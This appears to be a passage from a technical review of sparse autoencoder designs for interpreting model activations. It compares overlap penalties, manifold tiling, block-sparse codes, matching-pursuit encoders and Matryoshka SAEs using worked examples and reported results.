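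Full absorption is a clearer weakness of the co-active penalty. In the Gemma Scope example, the latent for words starting with S does not fire on "short", and a latent specific to that word fires instead. If the two never fire together, the penalty on the pair is zero, however similar their directions are. C²R and OrtSAE can still act on the pair because they compare directions regardless of when the latents fire. Choi and colleagues did not test for absorption.

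### Do selective constraints cost less?

Selective constraints clearly harm reconstruction less than regularising every latent value, as the AEN-SAE does. Its explained variance was 0.04 to 0.05 lower than TopK's on Pythia and 0.18 to 0.31 lower on Llama, though the two also enforce sparsity by entirely different methods. The difference between selective constraints and uniform overlap penalties is much smaller. In Jin and colleagues' five runs, OrtSAE's KL score was only 0.0006 below BatchTopK's, which is within the confidence intervals. That leaves little room for a more selective penalty to improve on it.

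The difference is small partly because even a uniform penalty is selective in practice. Squared cosines are tiny for nearly perpendicular pairs, so penalising them mainly affects the few pairs that overlap strongly. The choice of pairs matters most for features that are similar but never occur together. OrtSAE and C²R both push the latents for such features apart, while the co-active penalty does not. If these features are rare, the damage would barely change average explained variance or KL scores, and none of these studies measured reconstruction separately for them.

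A proper test would train the same SAE twice, once penalising all pairs of similar latents and once penalising only those that fire together, with the penalty strengths set so that both remove the same amount of overlap. None of these papers reports such a test. Until one does, the better choice depends on the problem. Penalising only latents that fire together is a reasonable way to remove duplicates, but reducing absorption requires a constraint that also covers pairs that fire on different inputs.

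## Can grouped, hierarchical or curved structures reduce the conflict?

The constraints discussed so far keep the SAE's basic design, in which the code is a flat list of latents, each with one direction and one value. Other proposals change this design. Some activate directions in groups, some choose each latent based on those already chosen, and some arrange latents from general to specific.

Grouping directions can shorten the description of which latents are active, but it does not lower the error for a given number of non-zero values (L0). Choosing latents one at a time does lower the error at equal L0, at least on vision models, but takes more computation. Nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones seems to reduce explained variance by one or two percentage points.

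### What a circle costs a flat code

The circle formed by the days of the week shows why some features are hard to represent both sparsely and accurately with a flat code. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and is centred on the origin, and each moment of the week has its own angle, so a day spans about 51 degrees.

If an SAE may use only one latent for this feature, the best choice is the latent whose direction is closest. At an angle φ from that direction, the best value is cos φ and the squared error is sin²φ. With m evenly spaced directions (two or more), the average error is

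½ − (m/4π) sin(2π/m).

A single direction does even worse than this formula suggests, because its latent can't be negative and so misses half the circle entirely.

| Directions in the dictionary | Active at a time | Average share of squared length lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 1 | 75% |
| 2 (opposite) | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 1 | 18% |
| 7 | 1 | 6.4% |
| 14 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 4 (two opposite pairs at right angles) | 2 | 0% |

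A flat code can therefore represent the feature in two ways. It can use many latents with one active at a time, and doubling their number then cuts the error to about a quarter. Or it can use four latents with two active, which lets a ReLU encoder represent the feature exactly but adds 2 to the number of active latents whenever the feature is present.

The first option needs many more directions in higher dimensions. Fourteen directions put every point on the circle within 13 degrees of one of them, but a sphere needs at least 80 to do the same. Three pairs of opposite directions would reconstruct the sphere exactly, with three latents active.

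Neighbouring directions also overlap more as their number grows, with a cosine of 0.62 for seven directions and 0.90 for fourteen. A uniform overlap penalty would discourage covering the circle this finely, but a penalty only on latents that fire together would not, as long as only one fires at a time.

### How SAEs represent curved concepts

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how real SAEs handle such features. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface in activation space. They collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for nine concepts, including days, years, temperatures, ages and colours. Plotted along their main directions of variance, the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, with similar meanings close together.

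The model also seems to use these shapes. When the researchers moved an activation step by step along a curve, the probabilities of related words changed smoothly. For the temperature curve, these words included "cold", "warm" and "hot".

An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, like the two opposite pairs in the circle example. In tiling, each latent responds to one region, like the fourteen directions. Bhalla and colleagues also describe an inefficient form of tiling called dilution, in which many partly redundant latents fire at each point and no small group accounts for the manifold.

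They prove that an idealised encoder captures a manifold spanning k dimensions if the reconstruction error is low, k of the decoder directions span the same space, and the mutual coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). The coherence bound is Tropp's condition again. It rules out the pairs of opposite decoder directions that a non-negative code needs to represent a circle around the origin, so the theorem has little bearing on ordinary SAEs.

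To see when capture occurs, the researchers made artificial data from 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and k between 3 and 25. Capture was best near k = 4 and worsened at higher values, where redundant latents fired together. But four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average, so four active latents can't reconstruct such a sum exactly. The sparsity that best captures single manifolds therefore doesn't give the lowest reconstruction error.

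They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Llama, using 500 million tokens. For each manifold, they picked latents one by one and measured how well the chosen latents reconstructed it. Accuracy levelled off only after they had picked many more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, so they concluded that the SAEs were in the diluted regime.

The test may exaggerate the dilution. After choosing a latent, it removes everything along that latent's direction before choosing the next, which leaves no reason to pick the latent with the opposite direction, even though a non-negative code may need both.

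The evidence for tiling doesn't depend on this procedure. Many latents responded to a limited stretch of a curve, and neighbouring stretches overlapped. Most SAEs had latents for the last digit of the year, which fired on every tenth year, and others that tracked the decade. On the days circle, different latents responded to different days.

Tiling helps explain why separate SAEs learn different dictionaries, since a circle can be divided in many equally good ways. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs, the decoder directions matched poorly, but the codes for points on one manifold matched well. Tiling also makes it harder to interpret or intervene on one latent at a time. Strengthening a single latent can push the activation off the curve instead of along it.

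To find which latents belong to the same manifold, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model. It estimates a link between each pair of latents, which measures how strongly they tend to fire together or exclude each other given the rest of the code. The links should be positive between latents that capture a manifold together and negative between latents that tile it. They clearly separated the latents for days, colours and temperature, while the cosines between decoder directions did not. The comparison used only three latents for each concept, but it suggests that moving decoder directions apart would do little to organise the latents of a curved feature.

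### Selecting directions in groups

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds groups into the design with a block-sparse featurizer, which divides the latents into blocks of b directions and selects whole blocks. The values in a block can be positive or negative, and the length of the vector they form measures how strongly the block's feature is present. With b = 2, one block can represent every point on the days circle exactly. The vector's length shows that the text concerns a time in the week, and its two values show which time.

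If z_g is the list of values in block g, the training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ‖z_g‖ + α‖r − Dz′‖².

In the last term, r is the remaining error x − x̂ and z′ is a code made from the strongest unselected blocks. As in Gao and colleagues' TopK SAEs, this term helps keep parts of the dictionary from going unused.

Fel and colleagues tested three versions:

- **Vanilla** keeps the k blocks with the greatest length and sets λ to zero.
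- **Grassmannian** does the same, but keeps the directions within each block perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding, with one learned scale factor.
- **Group Lasso** uses the λ term and subtracts a threshold from each block's length. With a threshold of 1, the values (3, 4) become (2.4, 3.2), so their length falls from 5 to 4. This brings shrinkage back at the level of blocks.

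The Grassmannian version is a geometric constraint, but it applies only within a block. It does not push different features apart.

The researchers tested on artificial sums of manifolds, matching each manifold to the block that best predicted its presence and measuring how much of its variance that block reconstructed. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. But the test compares a whole block with a single latent, and one non-negative latent can reconstruct at most 25% of a centred circle. The low score shows that the SAE spread its features over several latents, but not that its total reconstruction was poor.

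The main experiments used activations from the last layer of the vision model DINOv3. Fel and colleagues trained each version with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 active blocks and up to 32 directions per block. For a fixed number of active blocks, larger blocks always gave better reconstruction. Their advantage over single directions shrank as dictionaries grew wider.

But these curves do not compare codes at equal L0. Thirty-two active blocks of four directions contain 128 values, while 32 ordinary latents contain 32. If a flat code may use the same directions with positive or negative values, grouping can't improve on the best flat code with the same number of values, because every block code is also a valid flat code. Grouping could still lower the error in practice by making training or encoding easier, but the published curves don't show whether it does.

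Grouping made single units more informative. For each ImageNet class, the researchers looked for the unit that best detected it, and blocks scored higher than single directions at every sparsity level. In the vision model InceptionV1, individual neurons and SAE latents each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. But one block of 16 directions covered all orientations, and three periodic patterns accounted for 89% of its variance.

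### Results on a language model

Bhalla and colleagues trained two related designs on Llama for comparison, and both explained less of the variance than most of the direction-based SAEs, which explained between 84% and 89%. MFA, a mixture of factor analysers that treats each unit as a region with several directions of its own, explained about 55%. SpaDE, whose latents act as points, explained about 62%.

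A likely reason is that both designs reconstruct an activation as a weighted average, whereas features in a language model are thought to add up. Suppose a text mentions one of seven days and one of ten colours. An autoencoder with a separate direction for each day and each colour needs 17 latents to cover every pair, but one whose latents are points that each represent a complete activation needs 70. Bhalla and colleagues prove that when two such features add up, points placed on their sums can't also lie close to the individual features.

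Fel and colleagues found the same weakness in MFA on their artificial data, where it scored 0.38. Adding its regions instead of averaging them raised the score to about 0.88. MFA's poor result on Llama is therefore not good evidence against block-sparse codes, which add their units together, but it also doesn't show that such codes would match ordinary SAEs on a language model.

### Counting sparsity when the units are groups

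Counting active blocks flatters large blocks, because the values inside a block are free. Counting every non-zero value ignores the fact that values in the same block always appear together, so a reader needs to identify only one block. Fel and colleagues therefore measure the number of bits needed to describe an activation to a chosen accuracy:

description length = which blocks are active + their values + the remaining error + the dictionary

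The bits needed to describe the dictionary are spread over all the tokens it describes. The number of bits needed to encode a value depends on the ratio of its variance to the allowed error. If the variance is 16 times the allowed error, the value takes ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits.

The largest saving is in identifying the active blocks, which takes log₂(G choose k) bits when k of G blocks are active. With 8,192 blocks of four directions and 16 blocks active, there are 64 active values, and identifying the blocks takes about 164 bits. A flat code that picks any 64 of the same 32,768 directions needs about 664 bits. If the values have the same variances in both codes, they take the same number of bits, so the flat code is worthwhile only if its greater freedom reduces the remaining error enough to save 500 bits.

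When the allowed error was 20% of the variance, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions. Fel and colleagues chose this error level because DINOv3's performance on classification and image segmentation barely dropped until more than about a fifth of the variance was lost. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance.

The advantage was less clear for the vanilla version, where the best block size ranged from one to three, so single directions were sometimes best. Fel and colleagues warn that the minima are shallow and that the exact block size is not reliable. The sweep also gave single-direction codes at most 64 active values, while block codes had up to 384. A wider range for the single-direction codes would have made the test fairer.

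Another test suggests that DINOv3's features have several dimensions. When the SAE was given blocks of up to 16 directions, it used about three directions per block on average, as measured by how evenly the variance was spread within a block. Features in a language model may have a different number of dimensions, so the best block size may differ too.

Description length also depends on how common each block is, since a code can give frequent blocks shorter labels. The formula above assigns the same length to every choice of k blocks. A short description is also not always easy to interpret. For example, three values that trace a familiar circle are easier to understand than three with no visible pattern. A comparison between grouped and flat codes should therefore report the number of active units, the number of non-zero values and the description length, all at the same reconstruction error.

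### Choosing latents one at a time

The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* keeps single directions but changes how the encoder selects them. Starting with the whole activation (minus a fixed offset) as the remaining error, it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the dot product of every decoder direction with the remaining error.
2. Choose the direction with the largest dot product, and use that number as the latent's value.
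3. Subtract the direction times its value from the remaining error.

In the earlier example, two directions have a cosine of 0.3 and the activation is d₁ + d₂. Both readings are 1.3, so suppose the encoder chooses d₁ first. Subtracting 1.3d₁ lowers the reading for d₂ from 1.3 to 0.91, because the two directions overlap. The final error is 3% of the activation's squared length, compared with 9% for the tied one-pass encoder. Some error remains because matching pursuit never corrects its first value. Orthogonal matching pursuit would refit both values and recover the code (1, 1) exactly.

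Each step of matching pursuit leaves an error perpendicular to the direction just chosen, which discourages the encoder from choosing similar directions for the same activation. This suits the hierarchical arrangement described earlier, in which "animal" and "labrador" are perpendicular but "labrador" and "poodle" may be similar. *From Flat to Hierarchical* calls this conditional orthogonality. Matching pursuit encourages this arrangement but does not enforce it. In the two-direction example, it chooses both latents even though their cosine is 0.3.

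As expected, matching-pursuit SAEs trained on four vision models had higher values of Tropp's cumulative coherence than standard designs across the whole dictionary, but lower values among the directions chosen for the same activation. The same was true for a four-layer language model trained on the TinyStories dataset, and Costa, Fel and colleagues (*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) also found this pattern on images of handwritten digits.

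So a dictionary's latents can overlap more yet interfere less, without any penalty on the angles between them. This fits Costa and Tolooshams's argument that overlap matters mainly between latents that fire together. Costa and colleagues also cite a theorem that matching pursuit can find the right latents in a highly coherent dictionary if the strong overlaps stay within small groups.

Matching-pursuit SAEs also explained more variance than ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at comparable sparsity on SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT, with 25 times as many latents as activation entries. Each of these results comes from a single training run. When Costa and colleagues fixed k at 10 on the handwritten digits and increased the number of latents, the matching-pursuit SAE's reconstruction kept improving while the others levelled off. It also had about half as many parameters for the same number of latents,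 because its encoder and decoder share their directions.

These curves do not show how big the gain would be on a large language model. Engels and colleagues gained little from a similar algorithm on Gemma Scope SAEs, but they did not retrain the dictionaries. Training the dictionary together with the stronger encoder could help more, as it did for Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder.

Another advantage of the matching-pursuit SAE is that k can change after training. Each encoding step lowers the squared error by the square of the chosen latent's value, so extra steps never increase it. On DINOv2 and the small language model, TopK's error rose when k went well beyond the value used in training, while the matching-pursuit SAE's error kept falling. The encoder can also stop once the error is small enough, which gives complicated activations more latents than simple ones.

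A direct implementation of matching pursuit takes much more computation than a one-pass encoder because it computes a full set of dot products at every step instead of once. For an activation with 2,304 entries and 65,536 latents, each set takes about 151 million multiplications, so finding 80 active latents takes about 12 billion. Storing the dot products between all pairs of directions would greatly reduce the computation in later steps, but the table would have 4.3 billion entries. The steps also have to run one after another, which makes them harder to speed up on parallel hardware.

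### General and specific latents

The matching-pursuit SAE also did well on artificial data with a known hierarchy. Of the 20 features in the data, 11 were general, and three of those had three specific features each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption. Matryoshka SAEs avoided it in some runs, but introduced negative cosines, absent from the data, between specific features under the same general feature. When the true cosines between features at the same level were 0 or 0.3, the matching-pursuit SAE recovered everything. At 0.6 it only partly recovered the overlaps, and at 0.9 it used a single specific latent for each general one.

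This comparison somewhat favoured matching pursuit. The other designs had to match the true average of 1.36 active features, while matching pursuit could keep adding features until the error was small. The data also had the structure that matching pursuit's encoder encourages. *From Flat to Hierarchical* warns that the method may suit other structures less well.

Matryoshka SAEs build a hierarchy through the loss instead of the encoder. If x̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents only, the loss is

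L = Σ ‖x − x̂⁽ⁱ⁾‖², summed over several sizes m₁ < m₂ < … , plus a term for dead latents.

Suppose a general feature and a specific one are perpendicular, each with strength 1, and the smallest part of the dictionary contains only the general latent. With full absorption, this latent does not activate when both features are present, so the smallest part leaves a squared error of 2, compared with 1 without absorption. The nested loss therefore discourages absorption even though the full dictionary reconstructs perfectly in both cases.

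In principle, nesting can only raise the lowest error the full dictionary can reach, because training also has to serve the smaller parts. Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs for Llama give some idea of the cost in explained variance:

| Latents | k | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 64 | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.847 |
| 32,768 | 128 | 0.861 | 0.858 | 0.851 |
| 32,768 | 256 | 0.862 | 0.883 | 0.875 |
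| 65,536 | 128 | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.854 |

BatchTopK is the closest comparison, because these Matryoshka SAEs differ from it only in the nesting. Matryoshka explained 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points less variance with the smaller dictionary and 0.5 points more with the larger one. These differences are hardly bigger than the noise. At k = 128, for example, BatchTopK did worse with twice as many latents, which should have helped. Korznikov and colleagues' comparison on Gemma 2 2B suggests a similar or slightly larger drop in reconstruction quality.

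*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* introduces a hierarchical SAE in which each top-level latent has its own small set of more specific latents. The paper reports that this SAE reconstructs better and is more interpretable than a flat one. The SAE is also trained with a bi-orthogonality penalty, which penalizes overlap between encoder and decoder directions. This penalty is better suited to improving reconstruction than a penalty on decoder angles, because the overlap between encoder and decoder directions determines cross-talk.

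A hierarchical SAE should be compared with a flat SAE that allows as many non-zero values. If each of 32 active top-level latents can switch on one specific latent, up to 64 values are non-zero, so the flat SAE should have an L0 of 64. However, picking one latent out of 65,536 takes 16 bits, while picking one of the 16 that belong to a known top-level latent takes only four. A hierarchy can therefore have a shorter description than a flat code with the same L0 and the same error.
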